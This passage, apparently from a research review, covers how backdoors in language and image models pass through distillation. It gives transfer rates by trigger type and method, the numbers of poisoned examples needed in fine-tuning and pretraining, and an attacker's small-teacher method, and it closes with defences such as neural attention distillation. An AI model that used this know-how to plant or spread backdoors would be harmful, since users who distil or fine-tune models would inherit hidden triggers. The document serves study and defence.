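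A shared base model doesn't explain the conflict, because the teachers and students in the earlier test were all 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Sharing a base model may have helped the backdoor transfer in the later study, where the made-up word's success rate was 41.5% in the Gemma student that began as a copy of the teacher's original model and 17.0% in the smaller one. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 16.5% and 11.0%. But the smaller students also had less capacity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capacity from that of a shared base model. The difference in the amount of data would predict the opposite result, since the earlier students saw 52,000 prompts and the later ones 3,000.

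Most likely, a strong teacher and a target behavior that fits any prompt can together make up for a rare trigger. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model two equally strong backdoors with the same trigger, one for refusal and one for harmful compliance, and distilling both.

Rarity still seems to weaken transfer, since the composite trigger reached 85.5% in the student, compared with 41.5% for the made-up word. How the made-up word transferred at all is unclear. Tokenisers usually split an invented word into more ordinary fragments, which may occur in Dolly. The teacher may also have learned to refuse oddly worded prompts in general, and clean data contains such prompts too.

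### How sampling hides a small shift

In an invented example, one word of a composite trigger raises the teacher's probability of refusing from 0.001 to 0.004, and each of 3,000 distillation prompts contains one such word. A student that matches probabilities receives the raised probability on every prompt. A student that trains on text receives about 12 refusals instead of 3, along with 2,988 ordinary answers.

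On average, though, the two students receive the same lesson. If the teacher's text contains the token $y$, the gradient of the student's loss with respect to its logits is $p_S - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. Averaging over the tokens that the teacher might have written gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[p_S-e_y\big]=p_S-p_T,$$

which is the gradient for matching the teacher's probabilities with forward KL at a temperature of 1.

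In the example, suppose each response is a single choice between refusing and answering, and the student starts with a refusal probability of 0.001. Matching the teacher's probabilities pushes the student's refusal logit up by 0.003 on each prompt, or 9.0 in total. Training on the teacher's text pushes it up by 0.999 for each of the 12 refusals and down by 0.001 for each of the 2,988 answers, which is also a net increase of 9.0.

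The difference is that text adds noise, because the number of refusals varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about 3.5, so the push from text is 9.0 ± 3.5. With only 300 prompts containing a trigger word, the push would be 0.9 ± 1.1, and about 30% of such datasets would contain no refusals.

Two common practices would further weaken the signal in the text. Users often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes unlikely responses even rarer. At 0.7, the temperature De Muri and colleagues used to generate their distillation responses, the expected number of refusals in the example falls from 12 to about 1. Users may also filter out refusals. Deleting those 12 responses removes the signal from the text, but the probabilities for the other 2,988 responses still contain it.

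Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured the effect of this noise on the transfer of a general preference rather than a backdoor. They added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which made it favour a particular animal, and had it write number sequences. They then tested how well a student could recover the vector from those sequences. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when given the teacher's probabilities, but still fell well short after tens of thousands when given only the text.

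The two students set off in nearly the same direction, as the equal averages imply, and separated only as training went on. The vector can be broken into components. For one component, let $\delta$ be its size in the teacher, $\lambda$ how strongly a small change in it alters the predicted tokens, $N$ the number of tokens and $\eta$ the learning rate. After $k$ steps of training on text, the expected squared error is approximately

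$$\underbrace{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,\delta^2}_{\text{not yet learned}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N\lambda}\Big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\Big]^2}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

The left part shrinks with training while the right part grows. The right part disappears if the student sees the full probabilities. Training on text works worst for components with a small $\lambda$, because the student learns them slowly and they end up with the most noise. In the experiments, the error with 500 text sequences was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each time Chen, Ding and colleagues doubled the data, the lowest point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps.

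They also found that sampling several responses to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts. Each extra response improves the estimate of the teacher's probabilities for those prompts. A user who samples heavily from a teacher therefore gets closer to having its logits, perhaps including those that encode unwanted behavior.

Their analysis covers a single vector added to a frozen model, and they did not test whether it holds when training changes the weights. If it does, backdoors would be hard to transfer through text, because the weights that implement a good backdoor hardly affect the tokens on clean prompts, so $\lambda$ is small. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 text examples, which may have been far too few to transfer the backdoor. Their result shows that text protected students at that scale, but not whether it would with a few hundred thousand examples.

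### General traits do pass through text

Text can carry a teacher's hidden properties when those properties affect everything the teacher writes. In a parallel experiment, Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on questions from GPQA, a very hard science test, or on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, an easier one. They then distilled these teachers on the same two kinds of prompts, none of which contained a benchmark question.

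Students trained on the teachers' Dolly text gained an average of 4.81 points on GPQA, the same as students trained on the probabilities. Even students trained on text containing only numbers gained 3.17 points. The Dolly gain is about 14% of the gap between the students' original scores and their teachers' scores. If the same share of the backdoor had passed through text, the trigger would have raised refusals by about 13 points, but it raised them by less than one.

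The evidence for part of this contrast is thin. Mansurov and colleagues also used a clean teacher for only one student, Qwen3-0.6B. With number text, that student scored 1.5 points higher on GPQA when its teacher had been trained on the benchmark, a difference of three questions out of 198. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger, because the same student scored 8 to 9 points higher after training on the benchmark teacher's text than on the clean teacher's. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge, although the larger one already scored 89% and had little room to improve.

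*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a better-known case. In its main experiment, a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though owls appeared nowhere in the data. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model.

Later work has tried to explain how numbers could pass on a preference for owls. An early proposal was that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, so that making a number more likely also makes the animal's name more likely. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it to a small set of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

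Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not what the student does with it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that shifts its behaviour when added. They compared the average shift that an instruction, such as to love cats, produces in the teacher's activations with the average shift that fine-tuning produces in the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, while the shift in a student trained on ordinary numbers aligned little with the teacher's.

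Blank and colleagues then intervened on the vector in both the teacher and the student. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the teacher's instruction and only added the vector, the student did acquire the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A sizeable part remained, and they don't claim that the vector explains everything.

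This account also explains why the effect needs a shared base model. Some effects of a steering vector follow from its meaning, such as mentioning cats, while others are accidents of how one model represents things. Filtering the data removes the meaningful effects, leaving only the accidental ones for the student to learn. In one test, adding a trait's vector to the model OLMo 3 helped it predict numbers that OLMo had written with that trait, but made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen.

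Backdoors transferred through probabilities on ordinary text depend less on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The composite trigger reached 56.5% in Gemma-2B, which did not start from the teacher's weights, and T-MTB's French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral. On Dolly questions and Alpaca instructions, the teacher's probabilities can favour refusal or French, a pattern that any model can learn.

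Blank and colleagues compared low-rank adaptation with full training in three models, and in all three, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank adaptation. This weakens the case that text is safe, because Mansurov and colleagues used full training, and their text students may have avoided the backdoor partly for that reason. A user who distils with low-rank adaptation might not get the same protection. Full training doesn't block every hidden property, however, since benchmark knowledge still passed through text.

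### Why a condition is harder to transmit

Mansurov and colleagues argue that, under both accounts of subliminal learning, backdoors should not pass through text. A teacher with a preference for owls differs from an ordinary model at many positions in all the text it generates. A backdoored teacher is trained to differ only when the trigger is present, so its responses to clean prompts contain few divergence tokens.

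The steering account also suggests a further difficulty. Write the teacher's activations on a prompt $x$ as

$$h_T(x)=h_0(x)+g(x)\,v,$$

where $h_0$ is the original model's activations, $v$ is the direction that produces the behaviour and $g(x)$ is how strongly it is active. For a general trait, $g$ is roughly constant, so the student only has to learn $v$. For a backdoor, $g$ is near 1 on triggered prompts and near 0 on clean ones, so the student has to learn both the direction and the rule for when to apply it.

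If $g$ were 0.02 on every clean prompt, even a student that matched the teacher perfectly on those prompts would learn only a small, constant tendency to refuse. That would raise the false trigger rate slightly but create no backdoor. To learn the backdoor, the student needs clean prompts on which $g$ varies for reasons connected to the trigger. A composite trigger made of common words could provide such prompts, because $g$ might rise to 0.05 whenever one of the words appears.

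This extends the steering account beyond what Blank and colleagues tested. Their teachers had general traits, and a real backdoor may need more than one direction. But it fits the results, where transfer on clean prompts requires probabilities and is strongest when parts of the trigger are common in the data.

### When the teacher scores the student's own responses

Fu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student during on-policy distillation when a few prompts contain the trigger. Their main target behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the trigger was an uncommon word that fitted naturally into the prompt.

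The experiments used four teacher-student pairs: Llama 3.2 3B with another 3B model, Llama 3.2 3B with a 1B model, Qwen2.5 7B with a 1.5B model, and Qwen3 32B with an 8B model. Every teacher followed the trigger at least 85% of the time and gave harmful answers to at most 10% of requests without it. Each student answered about 10,000 prompts once and trained for 150 update steps.

When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, it exceeded 60% for several teacher-student pairs and reached 89.2% for the Llama 3B student. The false trigger rate generally stayed low, so the gap between it and attack success grew as more prompts contained the trigger.

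Students can learn a backdoor from the teacher's scores on harmless responses, including the students' own refusals. Fu and colleagues tested whether the transfer depended on students writing harmful responses by chance, which training would make more likely if the teacher scored them highly. They deleted every harmful response before the teacher scored it, and attack success still rose with exposure in much the same way. When the trigger is present, the teacher's probabilities at each position in a refusal can favour a different continuation, and training moves the student towards it.

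The next comparison kept the Llama 3B pair and 2% exposure, and changed only the distillation method. All the offline methods used the same fixed teacher responses. The number after each ± is the reported spread.

| Method | What the student trains on | Attack success (%) | False triggers (%) | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | Teacher's probabilities on the student's responses | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
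| Logit distillation, forward KL | Teacher's probabilities on the teacher's responses | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher's text | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Offline, reverse KL | Teacher's probabilities on the teacher's responses | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

On-policy distillation seems to have an advantage because the student writes the responses it is trained on. Reverse KL gave the smallest gap when applied to the teacher's responses and the largest when applied to the student's. This may be because the student can learn from a fixed harmful response how to continue once it has begun to comply, whereas a score on its own refusal directly affects whether it refuses or complies.

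These averages are uncertain. The reported values are all consistent with three runs on about 40 test prompts each, though Fu and colleagues don't state the number of runs. At that scale, the 20-point lead of on-policy over logit distillation is suggestive, but the 3-point lead of logit over sequence distillation is too small to be meaningful.

### The teacher's trigger-dependent difference

Fu and colleagues also altered the scores themselves to find which part of them carries the backdoor. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger word and compared the teacher's log-probabilities for the same response. Let these be $\ell_T$ with the trigger and $\ell_C$ without it. They split them into a shared part and a conditional part,

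$$M=\frac{\ell_C+\ell_T}{2},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\ell_C-\ell_T}{2},$$

so that $M+\Delta$ gives back the clean scores and $M-\Delta$ the triggered ones.

The Removed intervention trains the student on $M$ alone for both prompts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the teacher has a 0.90 probability of beginning to comply with the trigger present and 0.05 without it, and otherwise refuses, Removed replaces both probabilities with about 0.41. The Misdirected intervention keeps the differences at full size but swaps the clean and triggered scores for half of the pairs.

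Removed brought the conditional gap close to zero for all four model pairs. Misdirected also weakened the gap and reversed it in some settings. Fu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depends on a consistent link between the trigger and the change in the teacher's probabilities, and they base a defence on this.

Both outcomes follow almost directly from the design. Identical scores for triggered and clean prompts give a student no training signal to treat them differently, and scores that are swapped half the time give it no consistent signal. These students are mainly useful as controls, because they had the same kind of training on the same prompts with the same trigger words and didn't develop the backdoor. So neither the trigger word alone nor distillation itself can account for the backdoor.

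The mathematics of reverse KL gives some idea of how the difference acts during training. Let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$, and $\delta(v)$ the logarithm of the teacher's triggered probability divided by its clean one. Fu and colleagues show that the trigger adds an upward push on the token's logit of

$$p(v)\Big[\delta(v)-\sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)\Big],$$

up to a constant weight. Take the same invented teacher and treat complying and refusing as two tokens. If the student complies with probability 0.01, the extra push towards complying is about 0.05. If it already complies half the time, the push is about 1.3. Forward KL would give a constant 0.85. Reverse KL therefore starts slowly and then accelerates, so a user who checks the student early in training might see little sign of the backdoor. The calculation covers a single choice, and real responses give the teacher many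 positions at which to turn the student.

Fu and colleagues tracked one Llama student through its 150 training steps. As the conditional gap rose, the difference between the student's activations on triggered and clean prompts grew along the direction that represented the backdoor in the teacher. The steering account would predict this kind of change for a conditional behaviour, but Fu and colleagues didn't remove the direction to test whether that also removed the backdoor.

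### When probabilities matter most

With 2% exposure, training on the teacher's text produced a conditional gap of 50 points, compared with 53 for logit distillation. When the Dolly prompts contained no triggers, the average gap was 0.4 points for text and 27 for logit distillation. Access to probabilities therefore seems to matter most when the trigger is absent from the data.

The worked example explains why we should expect this. At 2% exposure, about 190 of Fu and colleagues' prompts contained the trigger, and a teacher that follows its trigger 85% of the time would produce the target behaviour on about 160 of them. At that rate, a single sampled response to a triggered prompt will usually show the behaviour. On a clean prompt, where its probability is 0.004, the behaviour usually doesn't appear in the text, so only the logits contain evidence of it.

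This comparison is between harmful compliance in Llama and refusal in Qwen and Gemma, with different triggers and amounts of data, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Training on text looks considerably safer than matching probabilities if the user is sure that no trigger has entered the prompts, and Mansurov and colleagues found that it transferred no less knowledge on GPQA. It offers little protection if the prompts came from the same source as the teacher.

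## When the distillation data contains the trigger

When some of the distillation prompts contain the trigger, the student may inherit the teacher's backdoor or learn one from the triggered examples alone. Sumit and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by comparing each distilled student with its teacher and with a student that saw the same prompts but had no teacher. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, students in two of the three model families learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one.

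### One string in two places

Sumit and colleagues used three teacher-student pairs: Qwen2.5 3B and 0.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, and Gemma 3 4B and 1B. They fine-tuned each teacher on 2,000 Dolly instructions. In 200 of these, they inserted a rare two-letter string and replaced the response with a fixed refusal. They put the string at a random word boundary for half of the teachers and at the end of the instruction for the other half. With three runs for each combination of model pair and string position, there were 18 teachers.

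Each teacher then answered 3,000 new prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger in the same kind of position. The student trained on these answers, with half of its loss coming from the teacher's text and half from the teacher's probabilities. For the test, Sumit and colleagues wrote eight versions of each of 120 further instructions. One version had the exact trigger, six had control strings of the same length, and one had no added string.

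The no-teacher students trained on the same 3,000 prompts. The clean prompts were paired with Dolly's human-written responses, and the 150 triggered prompts were paired with the fixed refusal.

Training these students tests whether a student needs anything from the teacher beyond the 150 refusals. It also represents a different attack, in which someone inserts complete prompts and responses into the training data. The results don't show that a backdoored teacher is harmless, because in ordinary distillation the teacher writes those refusals, and a clean teacher would have answered the prompts normally.

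### What a fall in selectivity means

Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of prompts with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so selectivity fell by 0.48 to −0.03.

In this case the backdoor failed to transfer. The students also refused 12% of prompts with no added string, so most of what they learned was to refuse more often in general. (Even a student that ignored the trigger completely would learn to refuse about 5% of prompts, because 5% of its training responses were refusals.)

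Gemma students with a randomly placed trigger also lost selectivity, from 0.86 to 0.54, but for a different reason. The backdoor transferred, as they still refused 79% of triggered prompts, but it also became broader, with refusals for control strings rising from 14% to 26%.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The control rates for the no-teacher students are calculated from their trigger rates and selectivity.

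| Family | Trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Distilled student, trigger | Distilled student, controls | No-teacher student, trigger | No-teacher student, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen | End | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama | Random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 15.3 | 12.3 |
| Llama | End | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 92.1 | 3.5 |
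| Gemma | Random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 20.8 |
| Gemma | End | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 87.7 | 10.6 |

All nine students trained with a randomly placed trigger were less selective than their teachers. With the trigger at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, and the Gemma students changed little. The gain depends partly on how selective the teacher was. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any odd ending, which left their students little room to be less selective. The Qwen students still refused 44% of prompts with the wrong string.

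The result for short strings does not hold for every trigger at the end of a prompt. When Sumit and colleagues gave Qwen teachers an ordinary eight-word sentence as the trigger, the backdoor became less selective in the students. The students refused 96% of prompts that ended in this sentence, but they also refused 56% of prompts that ended in other sentences, compared with 45% for the teachers.

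### How much the teacher adds

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students needed little more than the 150 refusals to learn the backdoor. Without a teacher, they refused 92% and 88% of triggered prompts, respectively, compared with 97% for both kinds of distilled student.

The Llama results also suggest that the students did not copy their teachers' boundaries between trigger and non-trigger. The teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61 across the three runs, but every distilled student's selectivity was about 0.91. If the students had copied those boundaries, their selectivity should have varied too.

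The teacher mattered more when the trigger's position varied. In that condition, the teacher raised the rate of triggered refusals from 15% to 47% in Llama and from 31% to 79% in Gemma. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the student gets 150 consistent examples when the trigger is always at the end, but sees it in 150 different contexts when it is inside the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but their experimental design doesn't establish it.

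Qwen looks like the clearest case of inheritance. After distillation, its 0.5B student refused 95% of prompts that ended with the trigger, compared with 62% for students trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities and only 10% for students trained without a teacher. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals to the same triggered prompts, so the whole difference between 10% and 62% must come from the 2,850 responses to clean prompts.

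Those responses contained almost no refusals, but Sumit and colleagues think they helped the backdoor transfer because a student can imitate a related model's style more easily than human writing. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human responses, so students trained on the teachers' text may have had more capacity left to learn the triggered examples. If so, the teacher's writing style mattered more for the Qwen student than the teacher's backdoor did. Training a student on clean responses from a clean Qwen teacher, plus the same 150 refusals, would test this.

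Training on the teacher's probabilities raised the Qwen student's refusal rate from 62% to 95% with the trigger and from about 22% to 44% with control strings. The teacher refused after nearly any odd ending, and the student may have inherited some of that tendency. The higher control rate could also be a side effect of learning the refusal more strongly.

### Where in the prompt the trigger works

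Sumit and colleagues also tested the models with the trigger moved to the other position. Qwen and Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused only 8% to 14% of prompts with the trigger inside. The three Gemma teachers, also trained with the trigger at the end, refused 44%, 84% and 89% of such prompts.

Their students did not inherit this. The distilled Gemma students refused 10% to 14% of prompts when the trigger was inside the prompt and 85% to 88% when it was at the end. Gemma students trained without a teacher showed the same pattern, at 11% to 12% and 77% to 79%. Where the trigger worked therefore depended on the student's own training data.

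This conclusion depends mainly on Gemma, the only family whose teachers reacted to the trigger in positions that their students' data did not cover. A stronger test would take a teacher trained with the trigger at the end of prompts and include some distillation prompts with the trigger inside. The Gemma teachers would refuse most of those prompts, so the student might learn to react to the trigger in positions that the teacher's original training never included.

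Where the trigger appears in a test prompt can also make a student look safer than it is. When Sumit and colleagues put the trigger inside the prompt, the Gemma students appeared to have lost almost all of the backdoor, but they refused about 86% of prompts that ended in the trigger.

### What the near-zero result could miss

When the distillation prompts contained no triggers, every student's selectivity was within 0.004 of zero, and the triggered refusal rate was at most 2.4%. Sumit and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with De Muri and colleagues' finding that ordinary backdoors with rare triggers mostly don't transfer through clean prompts.

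Exact matching can miss paraphrased refusals, as it would have with the student models of Mansurov and colleagues. Sumit and colleagues also tried a looser match that ignored case, spacing and punctuation. It barely changed the results, but it would not catch a paraphrase either. Their rate of zero is therefore good evidence that the exact sentence did not transfer, but weaker evidence that a general tendency to refuse did not transfer.

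Exact matching is less of a problem for students whose data contained triggered prompts, because they saw the sentence 150 times. But the experiment is also limited to one rare string and one English refusal, which is probably easy for an instruction-tuned model to learn.

Size is also confounded with model family. Qwen had the smallest student and was the only family that needed a teacher to learn a trigger at the end. Its students also differed from the others in pretraining and in how much smaller they were than their teachers, so the experiment can't show that size was the reason.

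The user's training method may also affect how strongly the backdoor transfers. In one Llama run with a randomly placed trigger, a 1B student had a conditional gap of 36 points when all its weights were trained and 6 points when it was trained with low-rank adaptation.

### A clean teacher with poisoned images

The no-teacher students learned from refusals without any conflicting training signal. A clean teacher would normally provide one, as image experiments show. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues kept the teacher clean and poisoned only the distillation images. They wanted the student to classify a deer as a frog whenever a small white patch appeared in the corner of the image.

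The obvious attack is to add the patch to pictures of deer and label them "frog", but the clean teacher still classifies them as deer. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on nearly all patched deer when the student learned from labels alone. The success rate fell as the weight of the teacher's term in the loss increased, and it was close to zero when the student learned only from the teacher.

Ma, Wu and colleagues avoided this conflict by first altering the images so that the clean teacher classified them as frogs, although people would still see deer. When they then added the patch, the label and the teacher's probabilities both favoured "frog". The teacher did not respond to the patch, but the student learned to associate it with the target class.

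They tested the students on ordinary deer images with only the patch added. The results depended heavily on how they had altered the training images. Six of the eleven methods produced attack success rates above 90%, whether or not the loss included the labels, while the weakest reached only 6% to 13%. A student distilled from the same teacher on clean images classified only 3% to 4% of patched deer as frogs, so the patch did not work without poisoning.

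The paper's poisoning rates are shares of the deer images, not of the whole dataset. Deer make up 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When the attacker replaced 10% of the deer images, or 1% of the dataset, the attack success rate was about 75%. When the attacker replaced all of them, it was above 95%. The 10% result is more informative, because replacing every deer image left the student no ordinary deer from which to learn the correct class.

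The paper also doesn't report how often the students classified deer images without the patch as frogs, which is needed to calculate the conditional gap. Overall accuracy stayed close to the clean student's, so a complete failure on deer is unlikely. A smaller bias could still be hard to see from overall accuracy, since only a tenth of the test images are deer.

Ma, Wu and colleagues report similar success on ten ImageNet classes, where the attack aimed to make the model classify Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. In their main results, the patch caused this error on 90% to 98% of Chihuahua photographs. But when they varied the loss, they reported a rate of at most about 19% for clean Chihuahua photographs with the patch, and explained that the patch alone generalised only weakly. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence.

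In both the image attack and the language experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the student trains on examples that pair the trigger with a consistent signal for the target behaviour. The teacher in the language experiment is backdoored and produces this signal in response to the trigger. The image attack uses a clean teacher, which produces the signal because the altered image causes it to make an error; the trigger is present but does not cause that error.

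This difference affects which precautions help users. Replacing a backdoored language teacher with a clean one would remove the refusals from the distillation data, provided the clean teacher writes all the responses. This would not stop the image attack, which starts with a clean teacher. A language version of that attack would need prompts on which a clean teacher already shows the target behaviour, and Sumit and colleagues did not test this.

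Ma, Wu and colleagues tried eight sizes of image student, from 3 million to 11 million parameters, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all of them. So small models don't seem to resist poisoned data as a general rule, even though the 0.5B Qwen student didn't learn the backdoor without a teacher.

### When the attacker runs the distillation

An attacker who controls the entire training process can use a teacher to poison a model with fewer computing resources. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who lacks the resources to train a large model and pays someone else, the attacker, to do it. The attacker wants to use low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer resources than full training, but a model trained this way often learns the backdoor poorly.

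One attack reverses the usual sizes of teacher and student. The attacker fully trains a small backdoored model, such as BERT, and uses it as the teacher of a much larger student. The student trains on the same poisoned data with low-rank adaptation, while also matching the teacher's logits and final internal activations. All the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to notice but the backdoor harder to learn.

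The table gives attack success rates in per cent on film reviews, averaged over four large models. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers.

| Attack | Low-rank adaptation alone | With the small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 35.9 | 94.4 |
| InSent | 49.2 | 97.9 |
| SynAttack | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| ProAttack | 65.3 | 98.7 |

The small teacher clearly helped compared with the no-teacher control in the middle column. For one student, attack success was 16% with neither logits nor activations, 72% with logits alone, 14% with activations alone, and 95% with both. The method also worked on mathematical reasoning, where success rose from 61% to 99%.

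But the poisoned data could produce the backdoor without any teacher. When Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights of the large model OPT on the same film reviews, the four attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The teacher only made up for the limits of low-rank adaptation.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

A 5% share of triggered prompts is high for a corpus collected with any care. How far the results of Sumit and colleagues apply to larger datasets depends on whether the share of triggered prompts or their number (150 here) determines whether the student learns the backdoor.

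The best evidence on this comes from ordinary training without a teacher. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger. In every model, 250 of these documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

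Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

A likely reason is that most clean examples don't contradict the backdoor. They teach the model what to do without the trigger, so adding more of them does not teach it to ignore the trigger. An image of a deer with the trigger patch does contradict the backdoor if a clean teacher still recognises the deer, which would explain why the teacher's term in the loss removed the ordinary image backdoor.

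But clean data does affect what the model learns. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent to run a hidden command once the date reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their 90% attack success threshold, however small the clean dataset was.

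The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models ran the command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%. In the terms used for students, too little clean data raises the false trigger rate.

The number of examples needed varies by backdoor. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for harmful compliance, in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The thresholds below are also based on different definitions of success.

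| Experiment | Training | Target behaviour | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | – | About 50 |
| Sumit and colleagues, Qwen with trigger at end | Distillation | Fixed refusal | 60 | 150 |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Low-rank fine-tuning | Hidden command | Fewer than 750 | Usually about 1,000 |

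Near a threshold, attack success can depend on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the same training with four random seeds, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7% even though the final training losses were almost identical. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. Most experiments choose poisoned examples at random, so an attacker who chooses them carefully may need fewer than those experiments suggest.

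In distillation, it is still unclear whether transfer depends on the number of triggered prompts or on their share of the data. Sumit and colleagues varied the number for Qwen but kept the corpus at 3,000 prompts, so the number and the share rose together. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the students refused 7% of triggered prompts after training on 60 triggered examples, 95% after 150 and 98% after 300. Fu and colleagues got substantial transfer from only about 50 triggered prompts in 10,000, but they used on-policy distillation, other models and a different target behaviour.

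If the danger depends on the number of triggered prompts rather than their share of the data, 150 of them would be as dangerous in a corpus of 300,000, where they make up 0.05%, as in one of 3,000. Adding clean prompts while keeping the 150 fixed would test this directly. The order of the data might also matter, because Souly and colleagues found that a long period of clean training after the poisoned examples slowly weakened a backdoor. Distilling on a suspect dataset first and a trusted one afterwards might therefore leave a weaker backdoor than mixing the two.

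## Tests of defences and audits

A user distilling an untrusted teacher can clean the teacher, screen the inputs, alter the teacher's signal during distillation, or repair and test the finished student. Researchers have tested defences at all four points, and several remove most of a backdoor. But the researchers knew the trigger, and some used it to choose the defence's settings, which a real user could not do.

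### Cleaning the teacher

Scanning a teacher before use can miss attacks such as SCAR, because the teacher has no working backdoor to find. Another option is to repair the teacher whether or not a scan finds anything.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses distillation itself to repair a backdoored image classifier. The user fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on a small set of clean, labelled images, which weakens the backdoor. The copy then acts as the teacher, and the original backdoored network is the student.

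The student learns to match the teacher's attention maps. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations. Squaring the activations and adding them up across the channels gives one grid, $A^l$ for layer $l$, which indicates where in the image the layer responds most strongly. The student minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p_S(x)\big)+\beta\sum_l\left\|\frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|_2}-\frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|_2}\right\|_2,$$

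where $\beta$ sets the weight of the maps. Before the repair, the network's attention goes to the corner that contains the trigger. Afterwards it mostly goes to the rest of the image.

The table gives percentages averaged over six attacks, for defenders who have 5% of the clean training data. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that contribute least on clean images, then fine-tunes the model. Mode connectivity repair looks for a cleaner model on a path between two sets of trained weights.

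| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4 | 80.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6 | 79.8 |
| Neural attention distillation | 7.2 | 80.8 |

Neural attention distillation left attack success at 35.9% when it used only 1% of the training data. Li and colleagues also used a different $\beta$ for each attack. They suggest raising $\beta$ until accuracy on clean images drops too far, which doesn't require the trigger.

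The reason the method works so much better than fine-tuning is not fully clear. Li and colleagues suggest that the maps can correct backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be quite right for squared activations, because the gradient for each activation is proportional to the activation and vanishes at zero. The explanation could hold for neurons that clean images activate weakly.

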